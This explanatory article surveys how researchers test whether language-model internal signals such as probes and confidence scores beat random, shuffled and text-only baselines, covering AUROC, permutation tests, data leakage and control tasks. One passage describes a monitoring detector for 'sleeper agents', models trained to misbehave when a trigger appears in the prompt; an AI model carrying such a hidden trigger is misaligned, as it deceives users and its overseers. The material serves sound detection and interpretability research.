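# Do a model's internal signals beat random, shuffled and truth-blind baselines?

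## Internal signals and the three questions a baseline can answer

An internal signal is a number that researchers read or compute from an AI model's internal state and offer as evidence about the model's answer, knowledge or behaviour. People use such signals to flag answers that are probably wrong, to watch for deception, and to study what a neural network has learned. Most signals derive from activations, the numbers a network's layers compute while processing an input. A large language model computes millions of activations for a single sentence, so it is easy to find some that correlate with almost any property. A signal therefore needs a baseline, which is a comparison score from a procedure that lacks some ingredient, such as the link to the truth, the model's training, or access to the model's internal state.

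### Four kinds of signal

In *On Early Detection of Hallucinations in Factual Question Answering*, Snyder, Moisescu and Zafar (2023) asked Falcon-40B, an openly available language model, two trivia questions. The first was which Mediterranean island has the resort town of Sliema, and the model correctly answered Malta. The second was which Scottish hero became guardian of Scotland in 1297. The model answered Robert the Bruce, but the correct answer is William Wallace. A reader who did not already know the answers would have no reason to trust one reply more than the other.

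A **probe** is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from activations. In *No Answer Needed*, Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) built one of the simplest. They gave models tens of thousands of questions from the trivia collection TriviaQA and saved one layer's activations at the last token (a word or word fragment) of each question, before the model had written anything. Then they let the model answer and marked each answer right or wrong. The probe is the vector w = μ_true − μ_false, the mean activation vector for questions the model got right minus the mean for those it got wrong. A new question, whose activations h are a vector of several thousand numbers, receives the single score (h − μ)·w / ‖w‖, where μ is the midpoint of the two means. The score is higher when the activations lie closer to those of correctly answered questions.

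A **value head** is an extra output that developers attach to a model and train to predict how well the model will do. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) sampled 30 answers to each trivia question. If 20 were right, the training data included the question 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know". The head reads the model's state at the end of the question and outputs a probability that the model knows the answer. The team retrained the whole model along with the head, so the training could change the activations that the head reads, whereas training a probe on a frozen model leaves the activations unchanged.

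A **confidence score** represents how sure the model is. The most common version comes from the output probabilities. Before each token, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. At the start of Falcon's answers, the probability was concentrated on a few tokens for the Malta question and spread much more evenly for the Scottish one. Other versions ask the model about its answer. Kadavath and colleagues showed a model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability of "true" as the score, while Cencerrado and colleagues asked for a percentage. A probe trained on correctness also produces a confidence score, so the categories overlap.

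An **attribution score** measures how much one part of the input, or one component of the model, contributed to an output. Snyder and colleagues used integrated gradients, a method that divides the probability of the output among the tokens of the question. The shares were concentrated on "town" and "island" for the Malta question but scattered across the sentence for the Scottish one. The scores don't by themselves indicate whether an answer is right, so the team had to train a separate classifier on them to predict that.

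For these two questions, the numbers were peaked and focused when the answer was right, and flat and scattered when it was wrong. This pattern held unevenly over whole datasets. On questions about people's birthplaces, classifiers that read Falcon-40B's attention scores (the weights the model gives to earlier tokens) reached an AUROC of 0.81, and those that read its activations reached 0.76. Output probabilities generally did slightly worse. Classifiers that read the attributions were close to random more than half the time.

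### What a high score means

A signal carries information about the truth when the two are statistically dependent. If S is the signal and Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, this means that P(S | Y = 1) differs from P(S | Y = 0), so scores are distributed differently for correct and wrong answers. This is a weak requirement, because the dependence may be slight, may run in the unexpected direction, and may play no part in how the model arrived at its answer. Dependence is also a property of a population of questions, so a well-chosen pair of examples cannot establish it.

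The usual measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, describes it as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores above a randomly chosen incorrect one. Ties count as half. Suppose three correct answers score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two incorrect ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The correct answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means chance.

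AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Multiplying every score by ten leaves it unchanged, and a high AUROC does not show that answers with a score of 0.8 are right 80% of the time. An AUROC of 0.5 also does not prove that a signal carries no information. If right answers scored either very high or very low and wrong answers always fell in between, the AUROC could be 0.5 even though the signal completely determined which answers were right.

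Another common measure is the share of correct answers among those with the highest scores. This is closer to how people use a signal, but it misleads more easily. If a model answers 90% of its questions correctly, and 90 of the 100 answers with the strongest signal are correct, the signal has done no better than a random draw, which would also contain 90 correct answers, give or take about three. The models that Cencerrado and colleagues tested got between 45.8% and 80.3% of answers right on one set of questions, which asked what country a city is in. Accuracy of 80% among the top-scoring answers would beat a random draw by about 34 percentage points for the weakest of those models, but would be no better than a random draw for the strongest.

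AUROC avoids this problem because a predictor that calls every answer correct scores 0.5, whatever the share of correct answers. But random guessing also scores 0.5, so 0.5 is a very weak baseline.

### Three questions and their baselines

| Question | Baseline | What the baseline lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Is there any link to the truth? | Random scores, or the real scores or labels shuffled among the cases | Any tie between score and truth |
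| Does the link come from what the model learned? | The same analysis on a network with random weights, or along a random direction in activation space | The training, or the learned direction |
| Does looking inside add anything? | A predictor that uses only text, length or output probabilities | A view of the model's interior |

**Any link to the truth.** The simplest baseline gives every answer a random number. A shuffled baseline randomly reassigns the real scores among the answers, which preserves their distribution and breaks only their link to the truth. Repeating the shuffle many times shows how good a result chance alone can produce, which is the idea behind permutation tests. Both baselines are "truth-blind" (a descriptive label, not an established technical term) because they produce a score or a selection without access to the property the signal supposedly tracks. Beating such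 a baseline shows that the signal and the truth are statistically dependent, but not where the dependence comes from.

**What the model learned.** An experiment in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows that beating chance can leave open whether a model learned what a probe detects. The experimenters trained probes on each layer of BERT, an early language model from Google, to tell positive from negative film reviews. Probes on every layer beat random guessing by a wide margin. The experimenters then replaced BERT's weights with random ones 100 times and trained the same probes again. At every layer, the results from the real network were statistically indistinguishable from those of the random networks, although the later layers showed a trend in the real network's favour. Even a random network turns different words into different activations, so a probe trained on labelled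 reviews can learn which words go with praise. The activations were linked to sentiment, but the reviews and the probe's own training could account for most of that link.

A random-direction baseline keeps the trained network but replaces the learned direction, such as w in the trivia probe, with a random one. It matters most when two groups of inputs are so far apart in activation space that many directions separate them. The same two checks apply to sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite activations as a few active units. A probe on an untrained network still learns from the true labels, so this baseline is not truth-blind.

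The trivia probe easily beats chance but can still lose to a predictor that sees only the question, whose wording gives a fair idea of how hard it is. On TriviaQA questions held back from training, Cencerrado and colleagues' probe reached an AUROC of 0.804 for Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. They also trained a predictor with the same right and wrong labels, but only on the question text, which a separate model had converted into numbers. It reached 0.852. The text predictor scored higher than the probe for five of the six models.

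The order reversed when the probe and the text predictor, both trained on trivia, were tested on birth years, the countries of cities and Olympic medals. The probe scored higher in 17 of the 18 comparisons; for the same Llama model on cities, it scored 0.732 and the text predictor 0.663. The text predictor had apparently learned what hard TriviaQA questions look like, which carried over poorly to the new questions. So whether using internal signals helps can depend on whether the test questions resemble the training questions.

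Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, found the same contrast among other researchers' published probes. Probes that predicted a user's age, gender, education and social status from a chatbot's activations had an accuracy of 0.94–0.98, but a classifier that only counted short word sequences in the conversation reached 0.92–0.98. By contrast, probes for whether a statement is true, trained on comparisons between numbers, judged statements about Spanish–English translations with an accuracy of 0.97, while a text-only classifier reached 0.49.

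A surface baseline may itself predict the truth well, and how well it does so determines how much a probe shows by beating it. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a probe predicted whether a model's program would pass its tests. The probe's AUROC was 0.881, against 0.657 for prompt length. This rules out length as the whole explanation but doesn't test whether other features of the prompt explain the result. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) used a much harder baseline, probes on the activations of other models that read the same question. Overall, a model's own activations predicted its correctness no better than the other models' activations did. They had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, but none in mathematics.

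Output probabilities can be either the signal under test or the baseline for a probe. They are a weak baseline when a model is confidently wrong. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.44–0.64 for output-based scores and 0.80–0.94 for probes. The gap closed on ordinary question sets.

A signal that loses to a surface baseline can still add information to it. A signal's incremental information is what it adds about the truth beyond a stated set of other measurements, so a test for it has to combine the signal with those measurements. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, asked Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, for the catalogue codes of hacking techniques and software weaknesses, and tried to predict which answers contained invented codes. Activations alone gave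 an AUROC of 0.944. A predictor built from the text, the output probabilities and the agreement between repeated answers gave 0.989, and adding the activations raised it to 0.991. On multiple-choice questions, adding the activations raised the AUROC by 0.029, from 0.820. However, *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information* (2026) proves that such gains can occur even when the added signal contains nothing new, because the baseline predictor may have been too simple to make full use of its inputs.

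### Present, used and useful

A signal that passes all these comparisons shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, their survey of the field, that activations can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later step uses. To test for use, a researcher has to intervene, for instance by removing the component of the activations along the probe's direction and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. If it doesn't change, the model may still use the information, since it may hold a second copy elsewhere.

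A model's activations sometimes contain information that its output does not visibly use. The models in *Claim Laundering* (2026) judge whether an AI agent's action on a phone succeeded. When the written record claimed success in every case, the open models' output scores barely separated real successes from failures, with an AUROC of 0.51–0.61. Probes on the activations reached 0.77–0.80, against 0.59 for a classifier that saw only the text. The probe figures cover all phone cases, not just those with a claim of success, so the size of the gap between the probes and the output scores is uncertain. In *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026), a probe could read correctness from the activations of six code-writing models, but it had no consistent advantage over the models' confidence. Pushing the activations in the direction of correctness did not reliably improve the code.

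A monitor can be useful whether or not the model uses the information it detects. Barez and colleagues cite a detector for "sleeper agents", models that researchers had trained to misbehave when a trigger appears in the prompt. The detector used a single direction in the activations to flag triggered cases, with an AUROC above 0.99. Its developers suggested that triggered and ordinary inputs lie so far apart that many directions would separate them. That weakens any claim to have found the mechanism of the misbehaviour, but the detector can work without identifying it.

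In Kirin's study of a small reasoning model, the usefulness of internal signals depended on the task. A probe on the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning on logic puzzles predicted the correctness of the eventual answer with an AUROC of 0.758, against 0.515 for the model's confidence in its own tokens. When a probe helped choose which 30% of finished answers to withhold, accuracy on the rest rose by 4.2 points. For picking the best of several finished answers, simple surface features did about as well as a probe. Every attempt to use the signal to make the model write better answers failed.

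Li and colleagues note that practical value also depends on the alarm threshold, whether the scores work as probabilities, and the resources needed to obtain the readings. The threshold is especially hard to set when errors are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 answers are wrong, and an alarm flags 90 of them but also flags a tenth of the correct ones. It would flag 1,080 answers in total, and only one in twelve of those would be wrong. A signal with an AUROC well above 0.9 can perform this way.

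## Shuffled scores and shuffled labels

How a signal is produced determines what researchers need to shuffle for the baseline. They can simply shuffle confidence scores based on output probabilities, because those scores exist before anyone labels the answers right or wrong. A probe is trained on those labels, so researchers have to shuffle the labels and retrain it.

### A signal that is already fixed

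Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, 700 of them correctly, and a signal gives every answer a score. Among the 100 answers with the highest scores, 78 are correct. A permutation test compares this with chance:

1. Take the k cases with the highest scores, here 100, and count the correct ones. The count is 78.
2. Shuffle the 1,000 scores among the answers, take the new top 100 and count again.
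3. Repeat this many times, for example 9,999, and record how many shuffles give a count of at least 78.
4. Compute p = (1 + shuffles at least as good) / (1 + shuffles).

A random set of 100 answers contains 70 correct ones on average, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.7 × 0.3 × 900/999), or about 4.35. The factor 900/999 accounts for the fact that no answer can be drawn twice. A count of 78 is 1.8 standard deviations above the average, and about 400 of the 9,999 shuffles would give 78 or more, so p is about 0.04. One fewer correct answer would raise p to about 0.07, so the evidence for a link is only moderate.

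The p-value is the probability of a result at least this good if the signal has no link to the truth, but it doesn't measure how strong the link is. With ten times as many answers, 724 correct answers among the top 1,000 would give about the same p-value, although the gain over a random draw would be 2.4 percentage points instead of 8. The size of the gain therefore matters as much as the p-value. The same procedure works with AUROC or any other measure in place of the count.

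Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, explain why the formula adds 1 to both numbers. If the signal has no link to the truth, the real arrangement of the scores is another random arrangement. When it is ranked with m shuffles, it is equally likely to take any of the m + 1 ranks, so it comes first with probability 1/(m + 1). *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) likewise explains that the formula counts the real arrangement as one of the shuffles.

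Many researchers instead divide the number of successful shuffles by m, which makes p too small. With 20 shuffles and a threshold of 0.05, this raises the false alarm rate from 1 in 21 to 2 in 21. It can also produce a p-value of exactly zero, which no correction for multiple tests can fix. In Phipson and Smyth's genetics example, a study runs 1,000 shuffles for each of 30,000 genes. About 30 genes would get a p-value of zero even if none of them had any effect.

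The number of shuffles also limits how small p can be. The *permutation_test_score* function in scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, uses the correct formula and runs 100 shuffles by default, so its smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.0099. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) used 20 shuffles per test, so even a result that beat all 20 would have a p-value of 1/21, or about 0.048.

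The calculation assumes the researcher chose the signal and k before looking at the labels. If they tried several signals and kept the best, they have to repeat that search for every shuffle.

### Answers that belong together

Shuffling is a fair comparison only if the cases are exchangeable. *Multi-level block permutation*, a paper on statistics for brain imaging, defines this to mean that, when there is no effect, rearranging the random errors in the data leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Answers to the same question usually break this condition, because some questions are easier than others.

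Suppose the 1,000 answers above are ten answers to each of 100 questions, and the model gets each question either right all ten times or wrong all ten times. If the score also depends only on the question, the top 100 answers come from ten questions. About 37% of random sets of ten questions would include at least eight that the model gets right, so 80 correct answers in the top 100 could easily happen by chance. But an ordinary shuffle treats the 1,000 answers as independent, so it would give this result a p-value of about 0.01.

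Researchers can take the groups into account in two ways when they shuffle. Whole-block shuffling moves all the scores for a question together to another question, which tests whether the signal separates easy questions from hard ones. Within-block shuffling exchanges scores only among answers to the same question, which tests whether the signal separates right from wrong answers to that question. In the example, whole-block shuffling would give a p-value of about 0.37, and within-block shuffling would give 1 because the ten answers to a question never differ.

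*Discriminative calibration* (2023) examines a related case, where a classifier receives labelled examples in batches and the examples within each batch share the same data. Shuffling labels across all batches gave p-values with the wrong distribution even when there was no effect to detect, while shuffling within each batch gave a valid test. The "groups" option in scikit-learn's permutation test function shuffles labels only within groups.

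Shuffling is sometimes unnecessary because the random baseline can be calculated exactly. Kirin used a probe to pick one of several answers to the same question, and calculated how often a random pick would be right. If three of five answers are right, a random pick succeeds 60% of the time, and the baseline is the average of these rates over all questions. Kirin computed its confidence intervals by resampling whole questions rather than single answers.

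Groups can also consist of similar texts. *Learning to Read Out* tested whether a probe could identify the categories of words from a small language model's output weights. Common or short words might be easier to classify for reasons unrelated to meaning, so the experimenters shuffled category labels only among tokens similar in frequency, length and several other properties. A probe that relied only on those properties would do about as well on the shuffled labels as on the real ones.

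Position in the text can have a similar effect. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, studied the chain of thought, the reasoning that Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B write out before they answer. They copied the activations from a single token of this reasoning into a second run, in which the model had to answer the same question immediately. They labelled the activations "recovering" if the second run gave the right answer and "failed" if it didn't. They then trained a linear probe to predict the label on each of 25 tasks, with separate questions for training and testing.

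Activations from early in the reasoning recover the answer more often than later ones. A probe could therefore score well just by picking up how far into the reasoning a token comes. Mehrafarin and Konstas built two controls for this:

- The **origin control** gives all activations at the same position one fixed random label. A probe can predict it only by recovering the position.
- The **within-position control** shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. Each position keeps its success rate, but which questions recover there becomes random.

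| Average AUROC over 25 tasks | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Real labels | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| Origin control | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Within-position control | 0.552 | 0.532 |

Both controls scored above 0.5, so the activations contain some information about position, but far too little to explain the results on the real labels. Selectivity, here the real probe's AUROC minus the control's, was positive for all 50 probes against the within-position control and for 49 against the origin control. The exception was Qwen on a task about judging causes, where selectivity was −0.021.

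That task also had the lowest selectivity against the within-position control, 0.042, and this figure is weak evidence of a link. The real probe's AUROC was only 0.524, so the control must have scored about 0.48. Nearly half of the difference comes from the control scoring below chance.

Position is unlikely to explain the results on the other tasks, but question difficulty might. The within-position shuffle mixes labels between questions, so a probe that detected only which questions were easy would beat it too. Swapping labels between nearby positions in the same question would be a stricter test.

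Mehrafarin and Konstas also used whole-block shuffling. They tested each task's probe on the other 24 tasks, and the probes worked better on tasks with the same type of reasoning. For Llama, the average AUROC was 0.71 between tasks of the same type and 0.65 between tasks of different types. The 600 pairs of tasks were far from independent, because each task appears in 48 of them, so the team shuffled the types among the 25 tasks instead of among the pairs. None of 100,000 shuffles produced a gap as large as the real one, so p was below 0.00001.

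When each text has its own sequence of labels, researchers can shuffle whole sequences between texts. *Refit the Probe* (2026) trained probes to track the state of small puzzles, such as a string of nested brackets, from one token to the next. Its control probes were trained on sequences swapped between inputs, which preserved the mix of labels at each position. On the bracket task, the control probes reached about 24% accuracy, which is what position alone would give, while the real probes reached 100%.

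### Why trained probes need their own shuffle

A trained probe can be tested like any fixed signal if the test cases are new to it. *Classification accuracy as a proxy for two sample testing* (2016) distinguishes this from a test that retrains the classifier after every shuffle. Shuffling with a fixed classifier tests whether that classifier beats chance, while retraining tests whether any classifier that beats chance can be learned from the data. Retraining also shows how well the training procedure does when there is nothing to learn.

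A linear probe can fit its training data perfectly even when the labels are random. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose it has 1,000 training examples from Llama 3.1 8B, whose activations at each layer are a vector of 4,096 numbers. To fit the labels exactly, the weights w must satisfy h_i · w = y_i for every example i, where h_i is its activation vector and y_i is its label, +1 or −1. That makes 1,000 equations with 4,096 unknowns, which have a solution for every possible set of labels unless one activation vector is a linear combination of the others.

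A linear probe can often separate random labels even when it has more examples than dimensions. Suppose coin tosses decide the labels of n points in d dimensions, and the points have no special alignment. The probability that a plane through the origin separates the two labels is

P = 2^−(n−1) × Σ C(n−1, k), summed over k from 0 to d−1.

This is the probability of getting fewer than d heads in n − 1 coin tosses. *On the probability of linear separability through intrinsic volumes* (2024) notes that some mathematicians call this result Cover's theorem. As n grows relative to d, separability changes abruptly from nearly certain to nearly impossible. *Fundamental limits of distributed multiclass classification from simple binary decisions* (2026) shows that, for large samples, almost every random labelling is separable once d is clearly more than half of n. With 4,096 dimensions, a linear probe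 could separate almost any random labelling of 7,500 examples, but almost none of 9,000.

High accuracy on the training examples is therefore no evidence of a link. Researchers test probes on held-out examples, where those trained on random labels usually score at chance. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) trained probes on 13 language models to sort cases into three classes by the state of the evidence. Accuracy was 69–91% with real labels and averaged 33.2% with shuffled labels, almost exactly the one in three expected from guessing.

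Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, trained probes on the activations for two country names to predict whether the countries share a border. Accuracy was 81–87% with real labels and averaged 49–52% over ten shuffles of the labels.

Some studies shuffle only the training labels. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), for example, leaves the activations and test labels unchanged, so a probe trained on shuffled labels is scored against the real ones.

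### What held-out data leaves open

A test example can be absent from the training set without being independent of it. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) describes such an error in an earlier version of the same work. The probe predicted from a model's activations which of two replies people preferred. Each pair of replies supplied two rows of data: the difference between the two sets of activations, and the same difference with its sign reversed and the opposite label. A random split by row put one row of many pairs in the training set and the other in the test set. The probe could classify a test row correctly just by having fitted the other row of its pair, and its accuracy was 84.5%. When the split kept each pair together, accuracy was 56.5–60.6%, depending on how the software shortened long texts.

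An ordinary label shuffle would have missed this error because it changes the labels of the two rows independently. That removes the mirror relation, so the control probe falls to chance and the real result looks sound. A shuffle that kept the two labels opposite would have exposed the leak, because the control probe would have scored well on meaningless labels.

Leakage can also lower a score. A second probe in the same work classified one reply at a time, and 74% of its test replies had their partner in the training data. Because partners share a conversation but have opposite labels, the probe tended to give test replies the wrong label. Its accuracy was 21.75%, far below chance. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) reports a similar case, in which accuracy at one layer rose from 24.4% to 56% when both members of each pair were kept on the same side of the train/test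 split.

The effect of leakage varies widely. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) tested hallucination detectors on questions about scientists, with several questions for each person. One detector, a small neural network trained on Mistral's activations, had an AUROC of 0.681 when all questions about a person stayed on the same side of the train-test split, and 0.867 when the split was random. Another detector for the same model rose only from 0.824 to 0.846. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), which tested probes for errors in reasoning, keeping variants of a problem together changed the AUROC by no more than 0.003 for any of five models. A shared source therefore does not always inflate a score, but researchers can find out only by splitting the data both ways.

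Small test sets are another problem because chance results vary widely on them. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) tested probes that predict whether a model's answers to medical questions are correct. With shuffled labels, the average AUROC over all layers was 0.488, but the best layer reached 0.622 for one combination of model and writing style. The real probes scored higher, at 0.71–0.77, but a best-layer AUROC of 0.62 would have been no better than the best shuffled result.

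To get the right null distribution, researchers have to repeat every step of the analysis that used the labels after each shuffle. This includes dividing the data into folds, the portions that take turns as the test set, because researchers often balance the labels across them. If they shuffle the labels but keep the old folds, the new labels are no longer balanced. *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation* (2026) shows the effect on a small depression dataset. The shuffled scores averaged 0.471 and reached 0.821 with the old folds, but averaged 0.499 and reached only 0.709 with new folds for each shuffle.

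*A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026), a paper on models trained on recordings of brain activity, points out that even a perfectly executed shuffle of the labels does not rule out every form of leakage or confounding. The medical study's shuffled labels therefore don't justify its conclusion that the probe detected correctness and not "spurious structure". If longer questions are harder and the activations record length, a probe that detects only length will beat shuffled labels. For the same reason, shuffling labels can't show that a signal provides information beyond what is in the text.

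### Control tasks

Held-out data also leaves room for memorisation when the same items appear in both training and test data. This happens constantly in language, because most words in a new sentence have occurred before. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, developed a baseline for this case. They studied ELMo, an early language model, with probes that label each word as a noun, a verb or one of 43 other parts of speech. Their control works as follows:

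1. Give each distinct word in the vocabulary one random tag. Common tags come up as often as they do in the real data.
2. Label every occurrence of the word with that tag, whatever the context. If "run" happens to draw "adjective", it is an adjective in every sentence.
3. Train a probe of the same design on the same activations to predict the random tags.
4. Test it on held-out sentences.
5. Subtract its accuracy from the accuracy of the probe for the real tags. The difference is the selectivity.

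The control task gives every occurrence of "run" the same random tag, so a probe can do well by recognising the word and memorising its tag. An ordinary shuffle would give each occurrence its own random tag, which a probe could not predict in new sentences. The highest expected accuracy on the control task is the share of test words that also occur in the training data, plus lucky guesses on the rest. The control therefore measures how well a probe can do without using anything the model has learned about grammar.

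| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

A probe with a hidden layer can learn more complicated rules than a linear probe. Here it scored only 0.1 points higher on the real tags but more than 20 points higher on the random ones. Its high accuracy on real tags is therefore weaker evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech, since the probe could have reached much of that accuracy by memorising words. Reducing the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 barely lowered accuracy on the real task and made memorisation harder. Dropout, the most common way to restrain such probes, did not help, and the one-hidden-layer probe's selectivity fell slightly from 4.5 to 4.1.

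The results were less clear for a harder task, finding the word on which each word in a sentence depends. For the control, Hewitt and Liang randomly assigned each word one of three rules, which linked every occurrence of it to itself, to the first word in the sentence or to the last. The probe with one hidden layer was right 92.3% of the time on the real task and 93.0% on the control, a selectivity of −0.7. A simpler probe had a selectivity of 6.6 but was right only 89.0% of the time on the real task. Hewitt and Liang say the more complex probe may still be worth using, because a simple one may miss some information about sentence structure.

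Later studies, including Liétard and colleagues' geography work, also use the word "selectivity" for ordinary shuffles. *Where meaning lives* (2026) uses selectivity as its main measure of how well activations predict psychological properties of words. With shuffled values, R² (the share of variation that the probe explains) was between −0.58 and −0.01. R² is negative when a probe predicts worse than the average would. Subtracting a control score of −0.58 adds 0.58 to the selectivity, so a high value can partly reflect how badly the control probe overfitted. Readers need to see both scores to judge this.

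### Objections to control tasks

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, agree that probes need baselines but object to how Hewitt and Liang built theirs. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks require "structure", meaning that the word alone determines the tag, and "randomness", meaning each word's tag is drawn independently. Together, these requirements remove the ambiguity that makes the real task interesting, so a control task doesn't look much like natural language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in English, but in a control task it always has the same tag. The best solution to a control task is a lookup table that returns the tag a word had in training, and the most common tag for a new word.

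They also question why a probe should lose credit for memorising. Knowing a language involves memorising many facts about individual words, so the probe with the highest selectivity may be bad at memorising, which the real task requires.

Their deeper objection concerns the purpose of probing. If the aim is to measure how much information the activations R hold about a label T, the quantity of interest is the mutual information I(T; R). A probe gives a lower bound on it:

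I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R).

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label before anyone looks at the activations, and H_q(T | R) is the probe's average loss. A probe with a lower loss gives a tighter bound. On this view, researchers should use the best probe they can train, however complex, and there is no distinction between reading a property and learning it.

Pimentel and colleagues propose replacing control tasks with control functions, which keep the real labels but degrade the activations. One such function removes all information about context by replacing each activation vector with a standard vector for the word. The difference between how much the original and replacement vectors reveal about the labels is what context contributes. They tested this on part-of-speech tags in 11 languages. BERT's activations, which reflect context, gave more information than fastText word vectors, which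 ignore it, in only five of the languages. For English, the gain was 4.4% of the total uncertainty about the tags.

For the other six languages, the estimated gain was slightly negative. This is impossible in theory, because discarding context cannot add information. It happened because the probes had limited training data and could not extract all the information in the activations. In the theory, information counts the same however hard it is to extract, but in practice some information is much easier for a probe to use. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge this and call for a precise definition of "ease of extraction".

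Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend Hewitt and Liang's distinction with the same mathematics. They write a probe's loss as

loss = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL(p ‖ q),

where the last term measures how far the probe's predictions q fall short of the best possible predictions p. The loss can be low because the activations contain a lot of information or because the probe has learned the task well. A single score can't separate these, so a control is necessary. Zhu and Rudzicz also prove that control tasks and control functions have nearly the same errors, if researchers measure both by loss and randomise thoroughly.

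Their experimental support is less convincing. They ranked more than 10,000 probe settings by each method and called the rankings highly consistent, but the rank correlations were only 0.09 to 0.16, where 1 is full agreement. Two versions of the same method, one based on accuracy and the other on loss, correlated about as weakly. So the choice of method mattered little, but neither method gave a stable ranking.

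Another problem with control accuracy is that it depends on the activations as well as the probe. Li, Cotterell and Sachan showed this in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) using GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. They compared two ordinary probes with a method that trains a prefix, a short series of vectors placed before the text, so that the model itself produces the label without an added classifier. They gave each distinct word a random tag, as Hewitt and Liang had done, and repeated the test on a GPT-2 with random weights.

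| Accuracy on random tags | Trained GPT-2 | GPT-2 with random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Learned prefix | 74.5% | 7.7% |
| Probe with hidden layers | 69.6% | 45.7% |
| Linear probe | 48.8% | 35.8% |

Control accuracy drops on the random network, so it doesn't measure only the probe's capacity to memorise. A trained model's activations make it much easier to memorise a tag for each word, probably because they identify words more clearly. Selectivity can also be misleading, as the prefix method shows. Its selectivity on the trained model was the lowest of the three, at 19.8 points against 40.8 for the linear probe, which would make it the worst choice. But on the random network it learned almost nothing even about the real tags, reaching 13.1% accuracy against 12.6% for always guessing the most common tag.

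Hewitt and Liang had used the same dependence to compare layers. A linear probe on ELMo's first layer was slightly more accurate than one on the second, 97.2% against 96.6%, but its selectivity was lower, 26.0 against 31.4. They suggested that individual words are easier to recognise from the first layer, which helps a probe without giving it any information about grammar. This is a reasonable use of control tasks, but it means that differences in selectivity between layers or models can reflect how easily a probe can identify words, and don't by themselves show which layer represents grammar better.

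### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, offer a way to measure how easily a probe can extract a property. Imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations for a set of words, but only Alice has the labels. She wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If both have a probe that predicts the labels, Alice only has to correct its uncertainty. A label to which the probe gives probability 0.99 costs −log₂(0.99), or about 0.01 bits. One to which it gives probability 0.01 costs 6.6 bits. The total is

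L = −Σ log₂ p(y_i | x_i),

where x_i is the activation vector and y_i the label. This is the loss that probes usually minimise, expressed in bits.

Bob doesn't have the trained probe, so the code length has to account for it too. Voita and Titov calculate this in two ways. In the variational code, Alice also sends the probe's weights, using fewer bits for weights whose exact values don't matter. In the online code, she never sends the probe. She sends the first 0.1% of the labels without using a probe, and both sides train one on them. They use it to encode the next labels, up to 0.2% of the total, then train again on everything sent so far and continue with larger blocks until Bob has all the labels. This code is short if the probe learns from few examples.

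Both versions penalise memorisation, because memorising a list of words requires a large probe or many examples. Voita and Titov tested this on Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech task, using a probe with two hidden layers. Sending the labels without predicting them would take about 5,100 kilobits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Online code, real tags | Online code, random tags |
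|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors (layer 0) | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kilobits | 302 kilobits |
| Layer 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kilobits | 515 kilobits |
| Layer 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kilobits | 717 kilobits |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, so selectivity would be negative. The description length was still much shorter for the real tags. The variational code gave a similar result, with 163 kilobits for the real tags and 267 for the random ones. Its training method removes units that the probe does not need. It kept 33 and 49 units in the two hidden layers for the real tags, compared with 214 and 137 for the random ones.

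Description length kept its advantage over accuracy across different probes. Voita and Titov tried ten combinations of depth and size at layer 0. Accuracy was misleading in eight of them, while the code for the real tags was shorter in all ten. The random seed also changed how accuracy ranked layers 1 and 2, but not how description length ranked them. Researchers still use the method, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes both codes as the standard ways to compute description length for neural networks.

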